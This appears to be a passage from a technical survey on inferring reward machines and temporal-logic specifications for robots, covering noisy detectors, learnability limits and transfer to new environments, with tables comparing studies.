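Reusing the machine would also require new labels, because the inferred ones are assigned to the cells of one grid. The inferred labels have no names, so a person would have to work out that "label 3" means the danger before marking it on a new map.

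### Machines built from demonstrations for robot arms

Two studies of simulated robot arms obtain reward machines in a simpler way. The first is *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation* (Camacho, Varley and colleagues, 2021), which had an earlier version titled *Disentangled Planning and Control in Vision Based Robotics via Reward Machines* (2020). The second, *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2024), reduced the manual work involved.

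| | Camacho and colleagues | Baert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | two blocks to stack, or three coloured blocks to put in their places in a container | two or three blocks to stack, put in place or build into a pyramid |
| Demonstrations | handcrafted; about 100 were enough for stacking | scripted, from one to six per task |
| Detection of events | hand-coded detectors, such as "red block in the gripper" | similarity between camera images |
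| Source of the machine | states and transitions from demonstrations, rewards from a fixed formula | events, states and transitions from demonstrations, rewards from a fixed formula |
| New at test time | random block positions, as in training | no change reported |
| Baselines | the same learner without the machine state, the denser rewards or both | a learner with the true machine and exact block positions |
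| Results | success rates plotted during training | reward and placement error plotted during training |

#### A map of progress from hand-coded detectors

Camacho and colleagues turn each combination of detector readings in the demonstrations into a machine state. They add a transition between two states if one follows the other in a demonstration. The machine is only partly inferred, because people supplied the detectors, the goal and the reward formula.

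The formula is a form of potential shaping. A machine state that is d transitions from the goal has a potential of γ^d, and the reward for each move is γ times the new potential, minus the old potential. With γ = 0.7 and both blocks on the table, the goal is two transitions away, so the potential is 0.49. Picking up a block gives a reward of 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.49 = 0, while a wasted move gives a reward of 0.7 × 0.49 − 0.49 = −0.147.

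The robot estimates the value of picking and placing at every pixel of a camera image. With the machine state as an extra input, its best estimates in this situation were −0.021 for picking and −0.152 for placing, close to the correct values. With the same rewards but no machine state, they were −0.073 and −0.090, so the robot sometimes tried to place a block when it should have picked one up.

On the three-block task, the full method found a good policy after 2,000 training steps. The learner with only the denser rewards needed 10,000 steps to reach an acceptable success rate, and the learner with only the machine state didn't learn a good policy.

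The reward machine helped most when the robot could see its progress only from the number of blocks left on the table. When progress was easier to see, because one block was smaller than the other or because the blocks changed colour once the robot had picked one up, the learner without the machine state also learned to stack them.

This machine stores no memory of the past, because the current detector readings fully determine its state. In the hallway, the patrolling robot's detectors would give the same readings after A as after B, so this method couldn't represent its task. Camacho and colleagues note that their construction assumes the task needs no memory, and suggest combining it with other methods when it does.

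The robot coped with random block positions, but it had met the same kind of variation in training, so this is evidence about its vision and control. The tasks with two red blocks and with colour-changing blocks have the same goal, so using the reward machine from one to guide training on the other could have tested the machine better, but each task was evaluated separately.

The order in which the demonstrations place the blocks could also matter for transfer. In the 2020 version, the demonstrations for the three-block task always placed red first, then green, then blue. Camacho and colleagues found that this gave slightly better results than varying the order. If the red block were missing, though, these demonstrations would contain no example of how to continue. The fixed order affects the guidance the robot gets along the way, but the robot's goal doesn't depend on it.

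#### Events found in video

Baert and colleagues identify subgoals from video frames without hand-coded detectors. A pre-trained image network turns each frame into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups similar frames. They assume that subgoals appear more often in good demonstrations than other situations do. The frame closest to the centre of each cluster becomes the prototype for one subgoal. An event occurs when the current frame is close enough to a prototype, and the reward machine's transitions follow the order of the events in the demonstrations.

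The method inferred the correct machine for all five tasks. Stacking three blocks took one demonstration because there is only one valid order. Putting three blocks in separate places took six, one for each possible order. The method doesn't generalise from some orders to the rest, so the experimenters had to know which variations to show.

They then trained policies with the inferred machines and with the true ones, using ten runs for each. Placement errors were generally similar. On the three-block stack, the true machine led to higher rewards. On the task with three separate places, the inferred machine led to a lower placement error, but only because two runs with the true machine failed to learn. They didn't report success rates.

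The prototypes make transfer difficult because each one is an image of the blocks at particular positions on a particular table. If someone moved the target positions, a correctly placed block might no longer match any prototype. The similarity threshold, which was tuned for each task, might also need adjusting. The part of the policy that places blocks takes an image of the next subgoal as input, so a new arrangement would also need new images.

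The machine for three separate places contains all six orders, which should help if one order becomes impossible. But the policy settles on a single order during training. Baert and colleagues propose making the policy switch to another order when a block becomes unavailable, which would be a useful transfer test.

### How far the recovered structure should carry over

None of these experiments used a recovered machine in a changed environment, but Shehab and colleagues' lists of solutions provide some indirect evidence. The solver must give every machine state a transition for every label, including transitions the expert never makes on the source map. If the data didn't determine one of these transitions, the solver could fill it in several ways, and the list would contain extra machines.

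In the first four-room patrol, the list contained only the six renamings of the true machine, so every transition was determined and the structure should be right on any map with the same four labels. In the task with the forbidden arrangement, the list contained more than 1,000 machines, a clear sign that the source didn't determine the structure. Researchers can check the list before trying the machine elsewhere.

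The check covers only machines within the size limit. Larger ones could also fit, such as one that rewards the robot for reaching B only if it has passed through the hallway. The check also leaves out the rewards, which the method finds in a separate step. The patrol machine with the added hallway reward has the right structure, so it would pass the check and still send the robot the long way round when someone opens a door.

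## A correct specification under faulty event labels or changed dynamics

A robot can infer the right reward machine and still fail in a new environment. Ardon and colleagues' single policy failed when the number of checkpoints grew, although its machine was correct. A robot can also fail because the detectors that supply the event labels make mistakes, so that the machine's state no longer matches the robot's progress through the task. Or the robot's actions may become less reliable, so that behaviour that used to satisfy the formula no longer does.

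Studies that start from a correct specification, usually a handwritten one, are useful here because they rule out inference errors. If a robot fails with the correct specification, it will probably fail with an inferred one too.

### What one misread label does

If the detector in the mug task misses the mug, the machine stays in "no mug", and the robot gets no reward at the desk even though it is carrying the mug. A false *mug* alarm in the corridor lets the robot collect the reward at the desk empty-handed. A false *wet* alarm sends the machine to "failed", a state it can't leave.

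These errors add up over a run. If a detector is right on 98% of steps and its errors are independent, it gets through a 50-step run without error 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). Three such detectors all do so only 5% of the time. Some errors are harmless, such as a second *mug* detection when the robot already has the mug, so the machine ends in the right state somewhat more often than these figures suggest.

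Rare events cause a further problem, because most of a detector's chances to be wrong come when nothing is there. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, published in October 2026, Parac, Nodari and colleagues give the example of an office with 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine. The detector has a 99% chance of noticing coffee when it is present and a 99% chance of staying silent when it is not. By Bayes' rule, an alarm is genuine with probability

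(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) = 0.65.

With a 98% detector, the probability that an alarm is genuine falls to 0.48. Transfer can make the labelling function less reliable even if the detector doesn't change. If the robot moves to a building with 400 cells and still only two coffee machines, an alarm from the 99% detector is genuine only 33% of the time, because coffee machines occupy a smaller share of the cells.

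### Keeping several machine states in mind

Li, Chen and Vaezipoor (2022), in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, treated the problem as partial observability, where the robot knows the reward machine but can't be sure which state the machine is in. They focused on predicting that state instead of deciding whether each label is true. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) extended the idea to a broader framework for deep reinforcement learning.

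Parac and colleagues use one of the methods from this work, which gives each machine state a probability. If b(u) is the current probability of machine state u and P(L) is the probability of the set of labels L at this step, the new probability of state u′ is

b′(u′) = Σ b(u) · P(L),

where the sum runs over all pairs of u and L for which the machine moves from u to u′. After one coffee alarm in the example, the robot gives "has coffee" a probability of 0.65 and "no coffee" 0.35. The policy takes these probabilities as an input, so a robot can learn to check again before walking to the office.

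The rule has the known weakness of treating each alarm as independent evidence. If the robot stays in the same cell and gets the same alarm twice more, its confidence rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96, even though a detector that mistakes a vase for a coffee machine will probably do so every time. The 2024 framework includes a recurrent network that learns such dependencies, but training it requires perfect labels. Parac and colleagues did not correct this weakness and report that it made little practical difference in their experiments.

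The simplest alternative is a threshold, which treats a label as true whenever its probability is high enough. In one test, alarms were genuine 80% of the time. A threshold of 0.7 worked well, but a threshold of 0.9 rejected every event, and the robot learned nothing. A threshold tuned in the source environment could fail the same way in a target environment where alarms are less reliable.

### Learning and using a machine with noisy detectors

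Parac and colleagues' method, Prob-IRM, also learns the machine from noisy labels. It extends *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024), which stored values in tables and therefore had to round the state probabilities. The new version uses neural networks and also works in continuous environments. It repeats four steps:

1. The robot runs episodes with its current machine and records the probability of each label at each step.
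2. For each recorded run, the method samples ten possible versions of what really happened. An event with a probability of 0.65 appears in about 65% of them.
3. A logic-programming system looks for the machine with the lowest total cost, which is the machine's length plus a penalty for each version it classifies wrongly.
4. If the machine's verdicts at the end of later episodes disagree too much with the true outcomes, the method learns a new machine.

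The last step assumes that the robot always knows whether an episode ended in success, failure or neither. A human supervisor could provide this information, but the assumption is a strong one for a robot working alone.

The experiments used random office maps and WaterWorld, a continuous environment in which the robot must touch moving coloured balls. The main tests added noise only to the detector for the first event the task requires, or to both the coffee and mail detectors in the task where these come in either order. The confidence levels were 100%, 90% and 80%. The baselines were the correct handwritten machine with the same state probabilities; the learner from Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, which treats every label as correct; and a recurrent network without a machine.

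| Task | Prob-IRM compared with the correct machine | Learner that trusts its labels | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee, then office | same final performance, slower to learn | good without noise, much worse with it | never reliable |
| coffee and mail, then office | comparable | good without noise, worse still with it | failed |
| four places in order | comparable, but worse at 80% | good without noise, failed with it | failed |
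| red, green and blue in order | close | good without noise, much worse with it | much slower |
| red before green, blue at any time | same | much worse with noise | slower, but solved it |
| red, green, blue and cyan in order | solved at every noise level | failed even without noise | no progress |

The failure without noise in the last row occurred because the older learner timed out when the paper's training setup added many conflicting examples at once.

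These are good results, but the 80% figure makes the noise sound worse than it is, because it measures the share of alarms that are genuine. With two coffee machines in 108 cells, a detector reaches 80% only if it is right at about 99.5% of steps. Such a detector has a 79% chance of making no errors in 50 steps, compared with 36% for the 98% detector.

Two harder tests on the coffee task are more informative about a correct specification. In one, simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes replaced the artificial noise. Their average F1 scores were 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for the decorations the robot must avoid. With these classifiers, even the robot with the correct reward machine fell short of optimal performance, and Prob-IRM did only slightly worse. Most of the loss therefore came from the classifiers rather than from inference.

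In the other test, the coffee, office and decoration detectors were all noisy, and the learned machine did better than the correct one. The correct machine can jump from its first state to success if coffee and office are true at the same time. With two unreliable detectors, every step adds a little to the probability that this has happened, and the run stops once the probability of having finished reaches 50%. If each step had a 1% chance of triggering the jump, the run would stop after 69 steps, although office runs can last 500. This probability grew more slowly with the learned machine. So the correct machine isn't always the best one for guiding a robot with faulty detectors. A robot could use one machine to act and keep the correct one for judging the result.

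At 80% confidence, robots did well on tasks that required visiting up to three places in order, less well with four and far worse with five. The paper attributes this to a shortage of successful runs without detector errors. If each alarm is genuine with a probability of 0.8, three in a row are all genuine 51% of the time and five in a row 33%. This is a reason to try transfer, since a robot could infer the reward machine in a source environment with reliable detectors and then use it where the detectors are worse. The study doesn't test this, because Prob-IRM learns and uses each machine under the same noise.

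Tolerating noise also makes it harder to notice valid exceptions. In an example from the paper, the robot may visit either A or B, and the learner has seen one success with each. Adding a transition for B carries a penalty of 6, while ignoring the visit to B carries a penalty of 5, so the learner keeps a machine that accepts only A. More visits to B can make it switch to a machine that accepts only B. The paper shows that the learner could keep switching forever, but calls this unlikely because each switch takes exponentially more runs than the last. In a new environment, though, a valid new way of doing the task would at first look just like a detector error.

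Another approach is to repair the labels. According to Parac and colleagues, a 2024 method by Verginis and colleagues learns a better labelling function alongside the reward machine and restarts if its estimates change too much. The method relies on repeated visits to the same state, which are easy to count on a grid but not in a continuous space.

### A small chance of slipping

Faulty labels make the robot misjudge what has happened, but changed dynamics can make the specification less useful even when the labels are still correct. For example, a robot given the formula G safe ("always stay safe") may have some unavoidable chance of slipping at every step. The table gives the probability that it satisfies the formula, and the last column gives the expected discounted penalty if the first slip has a penalty of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99.

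| Chance of a slip per step | Safe for 100 steps | Safe for 1,000 steps | Safe for ever | Discounted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 0 | 0.50 |

On a dry floor, the robot satisfies the formula with certainty. On a floor where it slips on 1% of steps, the probability falls to 0.37 over 100 steps and about 0.00004 over 1,000. Over an unlimited horizon it is zero, even for a more careful gait that slips on only 0.1% of steps. The careful gait keeps the robot safe ten times as long on average, but it no longer has a higher probability of satisfying the formula. A robot that could reach a place where it can't slip and stay there would still have a higher probability than either.

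The same jump from 1 to 0 also affects planning. If the planner's model leaves out slips that happen very rarely on the real floor, the plan's predicted chance of success is 1 but its true chance is 0. A nearly correct model is therefore not enough for planning over an unlimited horizon.

#### Why more practice may not help

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, by Yang, Littman and Carbin, proves that robots can't learn infinite-horizon formulas with the usual guarantees. The proof uses pairs of environments that look the same until something rare happens.

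The robot in the mug task might be in a room with two stiff doors, one leading to the mug and the other to a room with no way out. Each push opens a door with probability p and otherwise does nothing. If the robot keeps pushing the right door, it is certain to reach the mug eventually. But until one of the doors opens, the robot has no evidence about which is which and can only guess.

Yang and colleagues show that a learner needs at least

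N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

attempts to keep its chance of ending up with a bad policy below δ. For δ = 0.1, that is 16 attempts if p is 0.1, 161 if p is 0.01 and 1,609 if p is 0.001. The robot doesn't know p, so it can't know when it has practised enough.

A deadline removes the difficulty. If the robot has only 100 pushes and p is 0.0001, even the right door has only about a 1% chance of opening in time, so choosing the wrong door lowers the chance of success by at most about one percentage point. When p is large enough for the choice to matter, the robot quickly finds out which door is right.

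They also ran several published algorithms on a two-door problem of this kind, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell. They found the same pattern in a second environment adapted from an earlier case study.

Alur and colleagues independently proved a narrower version of the theorem, for "always" and "eventually" tasks. They also examined translations of tasks into discounted rewards. Even a translation that may change the robot's training environment can't guarantee that a nearly optimal policy for the reward is nearly optimal for the task. The table shows why this is plausible. As the chance of a slip approaches zero, the discounted cost shrinks smoothly, but the probability of staying safe forever stays at 0 until the chance of a slip is exactly zero.

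These results are about guarantees across all possible environments, so they don't mean that a transferred formula usually fails. They also apply to learning in an unknown target environment, whereas Chou and colleagues' robots planned with a model of their own motion.

#### Deadlines, discounts and prior knowledge

Yang and colleagues list several ways around the problem. Each has a cost when the task moves to a new environment.

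The simplest is a deadline, as in "stay safe for 100 steps". Many experiments on inferred specifications already impose one by stopping each run after a fixed time. But a deadline that suits one building may be impossible to meet in a larger one, so someone then has to update it along with the labelling function.

Prior knowledge of the target can also help. If the robot knows that no possible outcome has a probability below 0.01, it can rule out arbitrarily stiff doors. Jie Fu and Ufuk Topcu gave a guarantee of this type in *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (2014). Their method finds an approximately optimal policy for a finite time horizon, and the number of policy updates depends on the size of the environment, not the formula. Yang and colleagues point out that the guarantee depends on how long the environment takes to settle into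 a steady state, which people rarely know in advance.

A third way is to replace LTL with a less strict objective, such as geometric LTL, in which operators can expire. Other methods use an objective that gets closer to true LTL as a setting, such as a discount factor, approaches a limit. Yang and colleagues conjecture that robots can learn these latter objectives with the usual guarantees if the setting is fixed, but they leave the question open for geometric LTL.

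Some of these methods have a setting known to produce the optimal policy for the original formula, but that setting depends on the environment's transition probabilities. A value that works on a dry floor may therefore need retuning on a slippery one, even though the formula stays the same. Littman and colleagues had criticised rewards for the same problem.

Finally, an algorithm can return the best policy it has found with a bound on how far that policy may be from optimal, though the bound can be too loose to be informative.

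### New formulas on a familiar map

A robot with a correct specification, accurate labels and reliable actions still has to turn a formula into behaviour. In *LTL-Transfer*, Liu, Shah and colleagues (2022) tested how well a robot can do this for formulas it has never seen. Their robot practises 50 formulas, then reuses the learned skills on new ones without further training.

Each skill in this method moves the reward machine along one transition and has two conditions, one that stays true while the robot is moving and one that becomes true when it arrives. The method runs each learned policy from every cell of the map to estimate how often it leads to each transition. For a new formula, it builds the reward machine, deletes the transitions for which it has no safe skill and looks for a path to success through the rest. If a skill fails to move the machine forward, the robot tries the next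 best one, and the robot stops when it has no skills left to try.

The first condition matters for safety. Suppose a robot has learned to fetch an axe and now has to fetch wood, but must not touch the wood until it has the axe. If its learned route to the axe runs through the wood, combining skills by destination alone would break the rule. LTL-Transfer doesn't start the task unless it has a skill that avoids the wood.

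The tests used four 19-by-19 grids in the style of Minecraft, with nine types of object and 500 new formulas. The robot satisfied more than 90% of them and never violated a safety constraint. The authors compared it with three baselines:

- LTL2Action, a neural network that reads the formula, did nearly as well on tasks that can't fail irrecoverably. On the others, it broke constraints about as often as random actions did.
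- LPOPL, the method that supplied the original policies, did worse than random actions, because it attempts only formulas that are left over when the robot has completed part of a practised one.
- The random policy had 500 steps to complete each task.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to LTL2Action, because Liu and colleagues trained it on only the same 50 formulas and say their own approach needs orders of magnitude fewer formulas. Still, refusing to start is much better than breaking a rule, especially for a physical robot.

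Success depended heavily on the type of ordering. The robot almost always succeeded with "soft" orders such as F(mug ∧ F desk), which let it pass the desk early as long as it comes back. Success was lowest for formulas with "hard" orders such as ¬desk U mug, which forbid reaching the desk before the mug. Chou and colleagues' grammar could express "before" only in the hard form. If a learner infers a hard order when the demonstrator meant a soft one, the formula therefore also becomes harder to carry out.

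Liu and colleagues also used the method on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, in a mock household of 25 cells. Spot practised two tasks in simulation, bringing a book to one desk and juice to another. It then carried out new combinations, such as bringing both to the same desk. The method was expected to complete eight of the ten test formulas and abort the other two for lack of suitable skills, and Liu and colleagues report that it did.

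Here the formula changes and the map stays the same, whereas users of inferred specifications usually want to keep the formula and change the map. The skills are specific to the map on which the robot learned them. If the walls moved, the robot would at least have to retest every skill from every cell and would probably have to relearn some. Moves in the grids also always had their intended effect, so the perfect safety record was achieved without any slips.

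### New maps with a correct machine supplied

In *Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer*, Azran, Danesh and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on a set of 6-by-6 grids and then moved it to grids with different walls, different object positions or a different order of places to visit. A handwritten program supplied a correct reward machine for each grid.

C-PREP plans on the reward machine before the agent acts. It treats the machine as a small decision process, computes the value of each machine state and finds the best next transition. The agent receives that transition's label as an extra input. In the mug task, the input would be *mug* at the start and *desk* once the robot has the mug. The agent also gets a bonus when it moves the machine to a more valuable state. The same labels appear in every grid, so a skill learned with the input *desk* can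 carry over even if the whole task is new.

The strongest baseline received the most recent label instead of the next one to aim for, and the same kind of bonus. All the baselines also received a description of what had changed, such as the positions of the walls. The table gives the average return for the two hardest tasks on the new grids, before any training on those grids. Completing the task gives a reward of 1.

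| Task and change | Best baseline | C-PREP with the description | C-PREP without the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| picking up and dropping off passengers, new positions | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| picking up and dropping off passengers, new walls | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| visiting places, new order | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.75 |

With further training on the passenger tasks, C-PREP also reached the same performance sooner than the best baseline. Averaged over all performance levels, it needed 42% less training when the positions changed and 23% less when the walls changed. On the simplest task, reaching one destination, it had no clear advantage.

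The gains before training were 12% for new positions and 37% for new walls, but each figure comes from only five training runs. With new walls, the standard deviation was about 0.25 for both methods, larger than the difference between their scores. The result for a new order is much more convincing, because every baseline scored 0 and C-PREP without the description scored 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.02.

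The last column is the most relevant to inferred specifications. When only the order changed, the machine contained everything the agent needed, and the separate description hindered it. When the passengers moved, the same method without the description scored zero. The machines for these tasks were too coarse to distinguish most of the layouts, so they gave the agent the next step but not where to carry it out. A correct machine can transfer the order of a task, but the agent still needs a map or sensors to find the locations.

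Training in the source environment can also hurt performance in a new one. With new passenger positions, the pretrained baselines without C-PREP earned less total reward while training on the new grids than agents that started from scratch. C-PREP with the description was the only method for which pretraining helped on every task.

*RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) moved robots to larger grids with the same handwritten automaton. The source grids ranged from 5-by-5 to 8-by-8, and the targets from 10-by-10 to 20-by-20, with extra obstacles or moved subgoals. As in *Automaton Distillation*, each transition of the automaton gets a single value from the source, here an average. In the target, *RLAF* uses these averages to rank runs and trains a reward function to give higher totals to higher-ranked runs.

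In some versions, the robot also mixes the source average with its own experience when it updates its estimate for a move. The source average gets a weight of ρⁿ, where ρ is between 0 and 1 and n is the number of times the robot has made that transition. If ρ is 0.9, the weight falls to 35% after the robot has made the transition ten times and to less than 1% after 50. A misleading value from the source therefore loses its influence quickly, whereas Xu and Topcu's copied values had no such safeguard.

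During training, robots that used the source averages earned consistently more reward per step than robots that didn't. Alinejad and colleagues also checked whether the scores measure progress, using 200 partial runs of a task in which the robot collects equipment and then fights a dragon. The robot finished the task 94% of the time when it continued from the end of a run with an above-median score, compared with 73% when it continued from the end of one of the other runs.

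## Test domains, baselines and direct comparisons with learned rewards

Researchers have inferred many specifications but have seldom used them in a changed setting. The table lists the main studies described so far. The studies in the last four rows started from a handwritten specification.

| Study | Domain and size | What people supplied | What changed | Compared with | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
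| Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017 | worlds with 2 and 77 states | propositions, dynamics, "always" form | nothing | the true formula | argued |
| Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2018 | small grid with coloured tiles | colours, lava rule, 930 candidates | one charger removed | an IRL reward on tile features | argued for the formula, run for the reward |
| Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019 | 8-by-8 grid | colours, dynamics, eight candidates | nothing | the 2018 method | argued |
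| Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2021 | 8-by-8 grid | colours, dynamics, sometimes two rules | nothing | two simpler searches | argued |
| Chou and colleagues, 2020 and 2021 | floor plans, simulated and real arms, a quadrotor | most regions, operators, usually the cost | map, start position or furniture | TeLEx, on the source only | run |
| Shah and colleagues, 2018 and 2019 | dinner table with eight pieces | propositions, three kinds of clause | a robot arm instead of people | one inferred formula instead of several | run |
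| Xu and Topcu, 2019 | grids from 5-by-5 to 9-by-9 | kinds of formula, rewards in both grids | regions, time limits, map size | the same learner with fresh values | run, as a warm start |
| *ILCL*, 2025 | navigation, wiping, peg insertion | task reward, relevant features | larger maps, wavy surfaces, steeper holes | five constraint and reward learners | run |
| Xu and colleagues, 2019 | roads, an office, a Minecraft-like grid | labels, rewards | nothing | two learners without the machine | left to future work |
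| Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, 2019 and 2020 | 50 or 100 office grids | labels, outcomes | object positions, during learning | nothing on held-out grids | not tested separately |
| Ardon and colleagues, 2025 | grids with two yellow checkpoints | labels with colours, outcomes | four or six checkpoints | learning from scratch | run |
| Shehab and colleagues, 2025 | 9 to 60 states | labels, dynamics, exact action probabilities | nothing | the true machine | not run |
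| *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, 2026 | 4-by-4 grids | the expert's behaviour after each path | nothing | randomly chosen paths | not run |
| Camacho and colleagues, 2021 | simulated arm, two or three blocks | event detectors, goal, reward formula | nothing new since training | learners without the machine state | not run |
| Baert and colleagues, 2024 | simulated arm, two or three blocks | scripted demonstrations, an image network | nothing reported | the true machine | not run |
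| *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, 2026 | office maps, moving coloured balls | noisy labels, outcomes | nothing | the correct machine, a recurrent network | not run |
| Littman and colleagues, 2017 | two 25-cell grids | the formula | a barrier | none | run |
| Liu and colleagues, 2022 | 19-by-19 grids, a 25-cell household | the formulas | the formula | three other policies | run |
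| Azran and colleagues, 2023 | 6-by-6 grids | a machine for each grid | walls, positions or order | agents that don't plan on the machine | run |
| Alinejad and colleagues, 2025 | grids from 5-by-5 to 20-by-20 | the automaton | size, obstacles, subgoals | learning without source averages | run |

### Small worlds and few targets

Of the 16 studies in the table that inferred a specification, five used it in a changed setting. Of those five, only *ILCL* also tested a learned reward in that setting.

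Most of the grids have about 100 cells or fewer, while a 20 by 20 metre floor divided into 25-centimetre cells has 6,400. Small grids let researchers compute exact policies and score every candidate formula. But they also make replanning easy, so we learn little about whether a robot could plan for the same formula in a full-sized building.

The true task was nearly always among the candidates, because the experimenters usually wrote the task themselves and then chose a language that could express it. The eight specifications in the 2019 gridworld included the right one, and the three kinds of clause in the dinner-table experiment were the kinds the task needed. There are two partial exceptions. Xu and Topcu's formulas needed separate time windows that the real task lacked, and in Shah and colleagues' air-combat test nobody had written down a true formula. In both cases the inferred formulas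 contained conditions that weren't part of the task. A household user's task might not fit the template either, so inference would probably be harder in practice than in the other studies.

People supplied the propositions in most studies. When a learner found its own, as with Chou and colleagues' quadrotor regions or Baert and colleagues' image prototypes, those propositions described particular places in the source environment. *ILCL* instead uses features such as the distance to the nearest red region, which mean the same thing on any map. However, people had to choose features relevant to the hidden rule.

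The experiments also used few target environments. Chou and colleagues planned on one new floor plan and one rearranged table, and Ardon and colleagues used two new numbers of checkpoints. If the new maps are a random sample of the maps a robot might encounter, one success out of one is compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate of up to 95%. Two out of two lowers this limit to 78%, and ten out of ten lowers it to 26%.

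### Two direct comparisons

A direct comparison tests an inferred specification and a learned reward in the same changed environment. Two studies clearly qualify, one from 2020 and *ILCL* from 2025.

#### A drone that asks which routes count

*Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Memarian, Xu and colleagues, 2020) simulates an aircraft flying over a map of buildings, trees, barrels and stones. A 3-by-3 square is a "building region" if more than six of its nine blocks are buildings, and tree, barrel and stone regions are defined similarly. People wrote these definitions, but they apply to any map, so nobody had to label the new maps.

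In the hardest of the three tasks, the aircraft fails unless it visits a building region, a tree region, a barrel region, a stone region and then a building region again, in that order.

The learner infers the task by asking questions:

1. It proposes a sequence of regions. The demonstrator tries to fly it, and the environment reports whether this completes the task.
2. If it does, the demonstrator records several flights that follow the sequence.
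3. The learner builds an automaton that agrees with the answers so far.
4. It fits a reward to the recorded flights with a neural network. The network reads the 7-by-7 area around the aircraft, the action and the current automaton state.
5. If the resulting policy fails too often, the learner finds a sequence that the automaton classifies wrongly and asks more questions.

It found the correct automaton for all three tasks in at most three rounds. An earlier guess for the hardest task accepted the right sequence but would also have let the aircraft start again after a wrong turn.

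Memarian and colleagues compared this with two versions of maximum-entropy IRL that also used neural networks. One had no memory, and the other had four bits that recorded whether the aircraft had visited each of the four types of region. All three learners trained on the same map. The table gives their average success rates on ten new, randomly generated maps.

| Task | Inferred automaton with a learned reward | Learned reward with four memory bits | Learned reward without memory |
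|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.002 |
| 2 | above 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.003 |

The learner without memory had already failed on the training map, because the right move depends on where the aircraft has been, so its poor results in the last column aren't evidence about transfer. With four bits of memory, the learned reward transferred almost as well as the automaton on the first task. The difference of 0.02 is no larger than the standard deviation of either result.

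The large gap on the third task also began on the training map. Memarian and colleagues attribute it to the repeated visit to a building region, which the four bits can't represent. On a correct flight, though, the bits are 0000, 1000, 1100, 1110 and 1111 before the five visits, so each stage has its own reading. They are still 1111 after the last visit. If the aircraft has to stop there, it can't tell that it has finished, and one more visit would count as a failure. If the run ends as soon as the task is complete, the bits are sufficient, and the low score must come from how the reward was learned. In either case, a fifth bit for the second building visit would remove the ambiguity, so the difference between 0.96 and 0.11 may depend on that missing bit.

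The best-performing method also learns a reward, and it differs from the baselines mainly in its memory, which the learner inferred rather than received from the experimenters. Memarian and colleagues didn't test a policy planned from the automaton alone, so their results can't show whether the specification would have transferred without the learned reward.

The questions also gave this method an advantage because they revealed which sequences fail, whereas maximum-entropy IRL learns only from successful demonstrations. Asking such questions is reasonable in a simulator, but a person might not want to try dozens of wrong sequences with a real aircraft.

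#### Constraints with the task reward supplied

*ILCL* compared the inferred formulas with stronger baselines and tested them under more varied changes to the environment. Three of the five baselines learn constraints on single states and actions, so they can't express a rule like "avoid blue until you reach green". The other two, Option-GAIL and Hier-AIRL, split a task into stages. They learn from demonstrations with adversarial training, in which one network is trained to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's.

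As with the aircraft, the baselines had trouble even before the environment changed. In the source version of one navigation task, *ILCL*'s violation rate reached 32.5%, which the paper gives as 50.4% lower than that of the best baseline, Hier-AIRL. Whether that difference is relative or in percentage points, Hier-AIRL broke the rule in most runs. Some baselines earned more task reward than the expert because they ignored the rule. In the new environments, nearly all the baselines broke the rule in more than 85.9% of runs, partly because they had failed to learn it in the source environment.

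The comparison was also uneven because the formula learner received the true task reward and had to find only the constraint. The two reward learners had to infer both from demonstrations, though they received extra features to help. Hier-AIRL often got stuck on the wiping task, as we might expect from a learner with a poor task reward. Giving it the true reward and having it learn only a penalty would have been a closer test.

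The formulas themselves were usually close to the truth. For one example per task, the authors counted how often runs that satisfied the learned formula broke the true rule. The rates were 1.3% and 18.5% for the two navigation tasks, 0% for wiping and 11.2% for the peg. The 18.5% came from a task in which the robot must visit red, green and blue in that order. Leaving out the exact distances, the true and learned formulas are

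F(red ∧ F(green ∧ F blue)) and ((F blue) U green) U red.

If the robot starts outside the red region and the regions don't touch, both formulas require the same order. If it starts inside the red region, it satisfies the learned formula immediately and can skip green and blue. The learned distances for red and blue were also slightly too large, so a robot that only just reached the learned region could miss the real one. Either error could go unnoticed in the demonstrations and appear on a new map.

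### Comparisons with a part missing

Several other studies come close to a direct comparison. In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Weichao Zhou and Wenchao Li made the most ambitious change of map, learning reward values in small grids of rooms and reusing them in larger ones. The agent has to find keys, unlock doors and reach a target. Ten demonstrations per task were enough to learn the values.

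| Task | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| key and door | 8-by-8 grid | 16-by-16 grid |
| key hidden along a corridor | 7-by-7 grid | 10-by-10 and 16-by-16 grids |
| maze with blocked doors | 2 rooms | 9 rooms |

Agents trained with the reused values learned the larger maps in far fewer steps than agents trained with the default reward, which is given only for finishing. This is good evidence that reward values on a machine can transfer to larger maps. But the machine's structure was handwritten rather than inferred. The method also failed on the two harder tasks without handwritten constraints on the values. The learned-reward baselines scored close to zero on the source maps, and Zhou and Li didn't try them on the larger ones.

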